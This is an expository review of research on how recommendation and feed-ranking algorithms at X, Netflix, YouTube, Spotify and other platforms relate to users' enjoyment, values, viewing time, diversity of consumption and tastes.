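### When a reply is an objection

Replies are a less reliable sign of enjoyment than likes, because a like nearly always expresses approval, while a reply can express delight or disgust. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined how this difference affects the feeds of 715 American X users.

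Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, describes a study in which participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, in September and October 2024. They also installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The researchers measured which values the posts expressed and compared them with each person's answers.

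The posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with people's values, while posts from accounts they followed tended to match them. The researchers attribute the conflict to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, and likes were far more common, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from likes. That fits the code Twitter released in 2023, which gave a reply far more weight than a like.

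Accounts of the study differ in how broadly they state its finding. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The research team's own article in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, makes a narrower claim. It says that people engage with plenty of posts that reflect values they share, and that the conflict with their values shows up in their replies. If the narrower claim is right, X could have learned more about its users' values by giving more weight to likes and less to replies.

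The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The team attributes this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. But Epstein also told Gault that X may carry more right-wing content, and some of the team's results are consistent with that explanation. X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people and protecting nature. This general tilt could conflict more with Democrats' values than with Republicans', regardless of which posts they replied to.

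The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch. Stronger support for that came from Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, even though he was disputing that the finding still held. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". In July 2026, X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend. Bier said this had cut ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to attract replies, by an order of magnitude. Engadget gives no data to support that figure, and its writer's own feed seemed inconsistent with his claim.

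People would want a feed to reflect their values, among other things, but engagement is a poor measure of those values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which feeds that users ranked by their own values differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Values are also an imperfect guide to enjoyment, because some people enjoy arguments.

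### Time that people would rather not spend

If people spend much of their viewing time against their own wishes, a system that maximises viewing time will partly be maximising time they regret. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that estimated how much of the time is unwanted. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

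The researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each of these apps, starting the next day. Once someone reached a limit, the software blocked the app. The feature was optional, but 89% of the group used it, and average time on the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who were content with their time on these apps would have had little reason to pay for something that locked them out.

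The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who hadn't been offered the money, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, without self-control problems. This unwanted time resembles the extra items in the model of the two-minded viewer. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Whether an extra half-hour on the app is a good sign could therefore depend on the person.

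People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. Most participants thought their smartphone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse. The people paid to cut back reported slightly higher well-being overall, by 0.09 standard deviations, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues estimated that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. Estimates of the total benefit people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

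The 31% could be too high or too low. The surveys walked participants through setting their limits, so just offering the feature would probably have had less effect. But adjusting the sample to match the country's population raises the estimate, and the experiment took place before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms. It also measured the use of whole apps, so its results do not show how much of the unwanted time came from recommendations rather than messages, notifications or boredom.

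### Using an app and wishing it away

Economists often measure a product's value by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Social media is valuable by that measure, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found in *Product market traps in social media* that the result changes when everyone gives it up together.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later pick an amount at random and make a real offer of that amount to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

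| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants on campus get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average user would therefore want about $50 to quit alone, but would pay to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each student who joins gives the others more to miss by staying away, so people end up joining an app they would prefer did not exist. The researchers asked users who wished an app did not exist why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, and the main one for 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. Entertainment came up less often.

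The share of users in the trap depends on which question they are asked. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on the app when asked about everyone on campus leaving it, but 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the shares were 46% and 57%. All four shares are far above the 5% of participants who would prefer a world without Maps, which was included for comparison because it has no social side. The participants were all students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do.

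A ranking system cannot detect this kind of reluctance. A student who opens Instagram only to keep up with friends leaves much the same records as one who loves it, and may enjoy many of the videos while wishing the app would disappear. The problem probably matters less for Netflix, because people can watch a film even if their friends don't use the service, though some watch a series so they can talk about it.

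### The case for trusting behaviour

Stated preferences are also flawed. Netflix's engineers found that people claimed to watch more documentaries and foreign films than they did, and evidence from DVD rentals fits that finding. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman analysed four months of records from an online rental service. Customers kept films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, significantly longer than films that people simply want to watch, such as action films.

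Customers were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the worthier one first. They reversed the order about 12% of the time overall, and renting the worthier film first raised that rate by only slightly more than one percentage point. The difference in how long customers kept the films shrank as they gained experience with the service.

These results suggest that a system that followed people's plans would recommend some films they then put off watching. They don't show that customers enjoyed the documentaries less once they watched them. Milkman and colleagues attributed the delays to present bias, the tendency to favour an immediate pleasure over a later benefit. This resembles the conflict between the impulsive and reflective parts of the viewer. The rental list may have been a better guide than behaviour to what customers would be glad to have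 seen, even though behaviour better predicted what they would watch that night.

Viewing behaviour is often easy to interpret. People who abandon a film after ten minutes usually didn't like it, and people who finish a series and look for another by the same writer usually did. Most of the evidence that engagement is a poor measure of enjoyment comes from social media, where the next post takes no effort to reach. Choosing a two-hour film and watching it to the end is more deliberate, so viewing time may track enjoyment better on Netflix than on TikTok.

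Social media companies also say that their users are happier with ranking. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in September 2026 that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said this happens because a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". Mosseri was objecting to a proposed Australian law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

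Constantin objects that Australian lawmakers want people to spend less time on the platform. That answers Mosseri's point about engagement, but not his point about satisfaction, which is measured separately. If satisfaction does fall sharply with a chronological feed, many people really do prefer the ranked one. But Constantin reports no satisfaction figures from Mosseri, and the result would depend on whom Instagram asked and how long they had been using the chronological feed. People chose which accounts to follow while the algorithm was hiding many of those accounts' posts, so they may need time to unfollow some of them. Constantin adds that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

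The Twitter audit found only a slight preference for ranked posts, which is hard to reconcile with a steep fall in satisfaction on Instagram. But both results could be right, because Instagram users may follow more brands than Twitter users do, and a survey about ten tweets captures little of what it is like to use a feed for weeks.

Companies could investigate this with surveys like those many of them already run. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are at the end of a visit, then checking whether people who stayed longer are more or less satisfied. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. They also suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they actually stayed.

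## How much do recommendations change what people watch?

Recommendations change what people watch, but some of the viewing that starts from a recommendation would have happened without it. Their effect is hard to measure because a good system recommends what people already want, such as the new season of a series they have been waiting for.

### What people would have watched anyway

People often use recommendations as a shortcut. Someone looking at a tent on Amazon may click on a recommended sleeping bag that they were about to search for anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) examined how common this is by studying products that had a sudden jump in visitors. If recommendations cause clicks, a jump in visitors to the tent should also send more people to the sleeping bag. The paper estimated that only about a quarter of the clicks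 on Amazon's recommendations took people to pages they wouldn't have visited otherwise.

Zielnicki and colleagues separated the effect of Netflix's recommendations from the effect of members' tastes, using 35 days of viewing by about two million American members. They needed cases in which people with the same tastes saw different recommendations, and these exist because Netflix randomly varies some of what it recommends. Suppose many members have similar viewing histories, but only some happen to see a thriller on the homepage. If those members watch it more often than the others, the recommendation is probably the reason. The researchers' model makes this kind of comparison across all members and titles at once.

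The researchers then checked the model against a randomised experiment. Netflix took eight groups of about a million members each and, for five weeks, gave one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, extra places on each group's homepage. Other titles lost places, and the researchers recorded whether the people who would have watched them switched to something else or watched nothing. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the homepage, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of replacing the whole recommendation system, which Netflix did not try.

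The researchers used the model to simulate such replacements. Engagement, which they defined as the chance that a member watches something on a given day, would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it chose titles at random. The real losses might be larger, because the researchers assumed that members would trust random suggestions as much as the current ones.

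Even 16% is much less than the 80% of viewing hours that Netflix attributed to recommendations in 2015. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one is based on days with any viewing and the other on hours, and because random recommendations can still lead people to something they like. But much of the difference arises because people who don't get a good suggestion can still search for a title, carry on with a series or settle for a less suitable film.

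The model also helps explain why people are so much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it. The next table shows how many people in every 1,000 might watch a thriller. The numbers are invented, but their proportions are close to the study's averages.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average members | 1 | 3 |
| Members Netflix would choose for this title | 16 | 30 |

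Among members Netflix chooses to recommend the thriller to, 30 in 1,000 watch it, compared with 1 in 1,000 average members who don't get the recommendation. Of the 29 extra viewers per 1,000, 15 are due to selection, because Netflix chooses people who are more likely to watch the thriller anyway. Two are due to exposure, the effect of a recommendation on average members. The remaining 12 are due to targeting, because the people Netflix chooses respond more strongly to the recommendation than average members do. In the study, selection accounted for 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%.

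In this example, about half of the people who watch the thriller after Netflix recommends it would have watched it anyway, so recommending it nearly doubles its audience among the people who get the recommendation. Targeting helps moderately popular titles most, because the biggest hits appeal to almost everyone and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people for the system to identify those people.

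Five of the study's six authors worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Their comparison with a randomised experiment makes the results more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's data. The results also concern engagement, not whether members are better off.

### Why a recommendation works

A recommendation can remind someone that a film exists, and it can also persuade them that they would like it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films the site was most likely to recommend and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from only one group.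 The researchers asked users how good they expected films from a second group to be, which brought those films to mind without endorsing them. They did neither with the third group.

Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films that the researchers left alone, 1.4% of those they only asked users about and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. Most of the increase therefore came from recommending the films rather than from reminding users of them by asking.

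Recommendations also changed what users expected of films they had not seen. When someone was very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It also raised the chance that they opened the film's information page from 1.2% to 5.7%. None of this requires a change in taste, since a person who has always liked slow detective stories may watch a particular one only after learning what kind of film it is.

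An algorithm's recommendations are more useful when the system has a lot of data about the person. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran an experiment for more than 20 weeks on the homepage of a major German news outlet. Some readers saw the articles in the order a human editor chose. For others, an algorithm kept the editor's first three articles and filled the fourth position with the article each reader was most likely to click.

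Readers clicked on the fourth article about 4% more often when the algorithm chose it than when the editor did. For readers with 50 visits, the increase was 18.5%. But the editor's choice got more clicks when the algorithm had little information about a reader. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, when past behaviour was a poor guide to what people wanted to read. For one week, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about individual readers, and its choices got fewer clicks than the editor's.

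### Variety for one person and for the whole audience

Recommendations can also change how varied people's viewing is. They can increase the variety that one person watches (individual diversity) while reducing the variety that the whole audience watches (aggregate diversity), or the reverse.

Suppose Maya, Tom and two friends have all watched the same hit comedy and the same hit drama. A recommendation system then learns their tastes. Maya now watches two crime series, Tom watches two Korean dramas, one friend watches two horror films, and the other friend watches two nature documentaries.

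| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Titles watched by the four people together | 2 | 8 |
| Genres watched by each person | 2 | 1 |
| Concentration of viewing | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The last row uses economists' Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. Two titles with half the viewing each give 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, and eight titles with an eighth each give 0.125. Each person's viewing has become narrower, while the group's has become more varied. The four friends have less to talk about, because no two of them have just watched the same thing.

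*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes something similar on Spotify in 2019. The study covered about 850,000 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, they all saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app. One group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The other saw ten podcasts that a neural network chose for them, based mainly on the music they listened to.

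The personalised row increased podcast plays by 29%. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer. Individual diversity, measured by how evenly each person spread their listening over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, was about 11% lower in the personalised group. Aggregate diversity, measured by how much listeners' mixes of categories differed from the average mix, was 6% higher.

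People who saw the personalised row also played about 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, which the experiment had not changed. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. The recommendations influenced what people chose without creating a lasting habit. Two weeks is too short to rule out slower changes, though, and the row stopped appearing once someone had played or followed a podcast.

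Netflix's experiment in early 2025 tested a smaller change over a longer period. For 60 days, the company froze the recommendation software for one group of members and gave another group every improvement its engineers released. The experiment included more than 8.5 million members. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements increased viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles each member played by 1.2%. The number of days on which members watched something rose by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the gain that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to using the current system instead of matrix factorisation.

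The concentration of recommendations, measured by the same index as in the table, fell by 5.7%, and the concentration of plays fell by 1.2%. Viewing moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The researchers explain this shift by saying that older software recommends hits when it cannot reliably predict what someone wants. Better software can identify the audience for a moderately popular title from the same amount of data, but it still has too little data on the most obscure titles.

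Members found more titles they liked, mostly because they tried more titles, and the titles were not clearly better on average. Members watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles that they gave a thumbs-up fell slightly, possibly because the better recommendations led them to try things they would otherwise have skipped.

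Other experiments have found that recommendations make the audience's choices more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. As Holtz and colleagues note, Lee and Hosanagar reported in 2019 that recommendations reduced aggregate diversity while leaving individual diversity the same or higher. This can happen when a system shows everyone the same hits. Suppose four people each watch a different title. If the system persuades them all to watch the same two titles instead, each person watches two titles rather than one, but the group as a whole watches two rather than four.

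The type of algorithm partly explains the disagreement. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated the same members choosing from the same catalogue under different recommendation systems. Compared with Netflix's current system, recommending the most popular titles made viewing 42.5% more concentrated, matrix factorisation made it 37.5% more concentrated, and recommending titles at random made it only 2.5% less concentrated. An experiment that replaces a list of hits with modern personalisation should therefore find more aggregate diversity, while one that introduces an older algorithm to a shop with no recommendations may find less.

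The results also depend on what researchers count. Lee and Hosanagar counted products, and Holtz and colleagues counted categories. The Netflix experiment counted titles, so it can't show whether members watched more genres or just more titles of the kind they already liked.

The variety in what each person chooses can keep falling as a system learns. On the German news site, readers concentrated their clicks in fewer news categories as they made more visits, especially if they had read narrowly from the start. Claussen and colleagues could detect this because their experiment lasted months.

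### How popular items become more popular

Most recommendation systems give popular titles an advantage. Each viewing provides more data, so the system's predictions are more certain for titles that many people have watched, and it recommends them more often. Those recommendations bring in more viewers and more data. This feedback loop can widen a small early lead even if the leading title is no better than the others.

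The loop can favour other kinds of items, depending on what the system rewards. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants chose one news article to read from a list of ten about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right, and said whether they would like or share it.

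In May and June 2025, the researchers first showed 432 people lists of articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to choose it, so they were roughly twice as likely to choose the top article as the bottom one. People tended to choose articles that matched their own politics. Those with the most extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they read, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

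In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each participant's choices changed the list that later participants saw. In the neutral version, everyone shared one list, and each click gave an article one point. In the other version, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate lists, and an article that someone liked or shared gained 101 points instead of one.

The shared list ranked articles from centrist outlets near the top, at an average position of 2.4 out of ten. On the separate list for right-leaning participants, they fell to 5.5, while articles from the outlets furthest to the right averaged 3.2. Compared with the neutral version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. People with strong views had moved extreme articles up the list by liking and sharing them,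 and people with milder views then clicked on those articles because they were near the top.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the separate lists and how much from the points for likes and shares. In the researchers' simulations, each change made clicks more extreme and more polarised, and the separate lists had a larger effect on polarisation. The conditions were also unusually favourable to the loop. A like or share counted for far more than a click, and participants had to choose from articles that were all about controversial subjects, whereas on a real platform they could have chosen something else, such as a cooking video.

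### Does YouTube lead viewers to extreme videos?

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. Researchers have since tested this idea, often called the rabbit hole, with automated accounts that watch videos and record what YouTube recommends next. Their results appear to conflict, partly because different researchers compared the recommendations with different things.

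*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, reports the largest of these tests, which used about 100,000 accounts. Each account played 100 videos from one part of the American political spectrum, for 30 seconds each. The first video on the homepage then came from the same part of the spectrum for 58% of the very left-wing accounts and 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. YouTube's recommendations had evidently adapted to the accounts' politics, though they still included some videos from the other side.

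The accounts next followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. On a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), the average score of the very right-wing videos that the very right-wing accounts saw rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. The researchers called such changes small. But this average included only videos that already scored at least 0.6, so it could not show a move from moderate videos to extreme ones. The share of very right-wing videos among these accounts' recommendations did show such a move, rising by 37%. The very left-wing accounts had no comparable increase.

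Channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet 36% of accounts came across at least one. Both figures can be true because small chances add up. For example, a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one encounter. The list of channels was broad, covering conspiracy and white-nationalist channels as well as categories called "socialist" and "religious conservative".

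An account that follows every recommendation shows where the recommendations lead, but not what a person would have watched without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the viewing histories of real Americans. Four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos as one person. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one chose the up-next video, one chose a random video from the sidebar and one chose a random video from the homepage. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories.

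On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people themselves had. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content and small for those who watched mostly centrist content.

YouTube can recommend many partisan videos to partisan viewers and still recommend fewer than they would choose themselves. Suppose a man chooses far-right videos 40% of the time, and YouTube recommends them to him 20% of the time. A researcher who looks only at the recommendations will report that he gets many far-right videos, while one who compares them with his own choices will report that the recommendations are more moderate than he is.

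The comparison has weaknesses. People had presumably found some of the videos in their histories through recommendations, so the histories don't show what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The histories also date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, so earlier warnings may have been right about the old system. And an average across 125 histories could hide a few people whom the recommendations led to more extreme videos.

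Real people also ignore most recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulated a system that recommends items based on what similar users have chosen. Simulated users who followed its recommendations blindly ended up with niche content, including extreme content. But those who chose what they liked best rarely picked such content, and the system could then learn to recommend it less.

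Evidence about real viewers fits this explanation. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites browsing records in which most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through links from other sites. Hu, Knox and colleagues gave people different recommendation algorithms on a YouTube-like site (*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, University of Pennsylvania). The algorithms had limited effects, apart from a slight rightward shift among conservatives. Participants tended to choose videos that matched their politics whichever algorithm they had.

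YouTube could still favour extreme videos before it knows anything about a viewer. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, tested this in the French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. In each of more than 12,000 sessions, an account with no viewing history started a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. Far-left and far-right political figures were disproportionately visible in the recommendations, and independent creators got more prominence than established newspapers and radio stations. The study measured what YouTube offered a newcomer who expressed no preferences, but not what French viewers chose to watch or how their choices would have changed the recommendations.

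The video an automated account starts from also affects the result. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) trained accounts on either obscure or popular videos, then followed recommendations from a starting video that was also either obscure or popular. The starting video influenced the recommendations much more than the training did, because YouTube gives a lot of weight to what someone has just watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar effect when accounts with a history of far-right viewing switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage. Two research teams could therefore train their accounts identically and still reach different conclusions because they started from different videos.

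## Do recommendations change what people like?

A recommendation can change what a person sees, what they choose, what they believe about an item and what they enjoy, but only a change in enjoyment is a change in taste. Suppose Netflix shows Maya a Korean drama labelled a 95% match for her. She may believe the drama is good because of the label, without enjoying Korean dramas any more than before.

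Researchers can use the platform's records to find out what Maya saw and chose. They usually have to ask her what she believes and enjoys, and one answer can mix the two. When she gives the drama four stars, she may be reporting how much she enjoyed it, or partly repeating what she read on the label.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but tended to shift them towards a "predicted" rating shown one point higher or lower. They did this whether or not the prediction was accurate, although they could detect when a system was manipulating its predictions. The experiment measured people's ratings of films they remembered, so it shows a change in stated opinion but provides little evidence about enjoyment.

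Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether predictions also affect people's opinions of something they have just watched. They first reported the experiments in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom, which none of them had seen. The researchers gave some of them a made-up prediction from a recommendation system that they would rate it 1.5 stars out of five, and gave others a made-up prediction of 4.5 stars. The table shows the average ratings people then gave.

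| When people saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 stars | Prediction of 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

The prediction had about the same effect when it appeared after the episode. By then it couldn't change how much people had enjoyed watching, so it must have affected how they judged the episode afterwards or how they used the rating scale. A prediction shown beforehand could still affect the viewing experience, and with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the two timings. Predictions also had less influence when the researchers described the system as unfinished. The gap between the high and low groups then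 shrank to a quarter of a star, which could easily be chance.

A second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommendation system to predict how each person would rate a show they had not seen. The researchers showed people the real prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised number rated the show 0.40 stars above the real prediction, and people who saw the lowered number rated it 0.12 stars below. Ratings averaged 0.13 stars above the real prediction among people who saw it and 0.14 stars above among people who saw no prediction, so showing an accurate prediction did not seem to distort ratings.

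The third experiment used jokes from Jester, an online joke recommender. Each of 61 people rated 40 jokes, each shown with a predicted rating, and the researchers altered 30 of these predictions by between half a star and 1.5 stars. On average, people's ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added or removed. Some people's ratings followed the predictions closely, while a few people's tended to move slightly the other way.

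This can make a recommendation system look more accurate than it is. Suppose Maya would give a joke three stars if she saw no prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of four. If her rating moves by the average amount, she gives the joke 3.35 stars. The system's error appears to be 0.65 stars instead of one, and its squared error 0.42 instead of one. The system then trains on the inflated rating and overestimates how much she will like similar jokes.

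Engineers cannot easily remove this distortion from ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings by calculation was very problematic, probably because the distortion varies so much between people and items. Some ways of displaying predicted ratings reduced the distortion in laboratory tests.

All three experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues measured ratings within a single session. They didn't test whether people shown a high prediction later chose more sitcoms like the one they had watched, or enjoyed them more.

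### Popular songs

People also take suggestions from each other's choices. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment known as Music Lab, in which the researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Participants could download a song after rating it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so that they could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

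Hits were bigger in the worlds with download counts. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a few songs get nearly all of them. When songs appeared in random positions on a grid, the coefficient was about 0.25 without counts and 0.35 with them. In a second version, which listed songs in a column with the most downloaded at the top, it was 0.20 without counts and 0.51 with them. The order of the list probably caused part of that larger increase.

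Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by how often people downloaded them without seeing download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Much of a song's success therefore depended on what the first few listeners in its world happened to download.

The main measure was downloads, which are choices. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data by dividing each choice into two steps, trying a song and then downloading it. They concluded that popularity made people more likely to try a song, but no more likely to download it once they had heard it.

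The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Krumme and colleagues simulated the market, giving each song a fixed chance of being downloaded by someone who had heard it. They took that chance from the listeners who saw no download counts. The simulated markets were about as unequal as the real ones, with a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the second version. But they chose the strength of the popularity signal to make the results fit, so a model in which popularity also affected how much people liked the songs might also have fitted.

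False popularity can become real. *Leading the Herd Astray* repeated the experiment with 12,207 participants but reversed the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs falsely shown as popular did become popular, although the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

Seeing earlier votes can also change how people vote. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit. Comments that began with one fake up-vote were more likely to receive real up-votes. A fake down-vote led to more down-votes, but also to more up-votes, which roughly cancelled them out. Votes show what people were willing to endorse in public, and someone may endorse a comment without having enjoyed it more.

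### How tastes could drift without anyone steering them

Recommendations could change people's tastes even if the system is designed only to predict those tastes accurately. If seeing more of something made people like it more, the system's predictions would shift to match, and it would show them still more of it. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models this loop mathematically. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook.

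Their system uses matrix factorisation, so an item's score (s) is the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. The system converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, which is 50% when the score is zero:

predicted chance = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

It then picks recommendations at random, giving each item a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score. β controls how strongly the system favours items with high scores.

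The model's main assumption is that people drift. If an item has a positive score, the user is a little more likely to like it than the system predicts. If the score is negative, the user is a little less likely to like it:

actual chance = predicted chance + γ × a × r

Here γ, between 0 and 1, represents how easily the user is influenced. The drift r equals 2.33 × s × e^(−s²). It is strongest for mild preferences and fades for strong ones, because people with firm opinions are harder to influence. The factor a keeps the result between 0 and 100%. If the score is positive, a is the predicted chance that the user won't like the item, and if the score is negative, a is the predicted chance that they will.

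Suppose Maya mildly prefers comedies to war documentaries, so comedies score 0.5 for her and war documentaries score −0.5. The catalogue has equal numbers of each, γ is 0.2 and β is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the system's predictions catch up fully with her behaviour after each round. In the researchers' model, they adjust gradually.

| Round | Comedy: predicted chance of a like | Comedy: actual chance | Documentary: predicted chance of a like | Documentary: actual chance | Comedies' share of recommendations |
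|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 69% | 38% | 31% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 75% | 31% | 25% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 25% | 21% | 90% |

Each time the system corrects its prediction, Maya's taste has already shifted a little further in the same direction. After two corrections, nine in ten of her recommendations are comedies. With β at 2, comedies would make up 88% of recommendations in the first round and 99% in the third. The calculation rewards the system only for more accurate predictions, not for changing her taste.

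Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the loop leaves a user's preferences unchanged only when the user has none. For anyone who starts with even a slight preference, the preference vector gets longer at every step. In simulations, the system recommended "problematic" items more and more often to users who began with some interest in them, even when those items made up as little as 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones helped lead users to them.

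The proof shows what would happen if people drifted in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. The model leaves out boredom, for example. Someone who has watched nothing but comedies for a month may want a change, and a friend may talk them into a documentary. The model also doesn't specify how fast people would drift, so even if it is right, a noticeable change might take a week or a decade.

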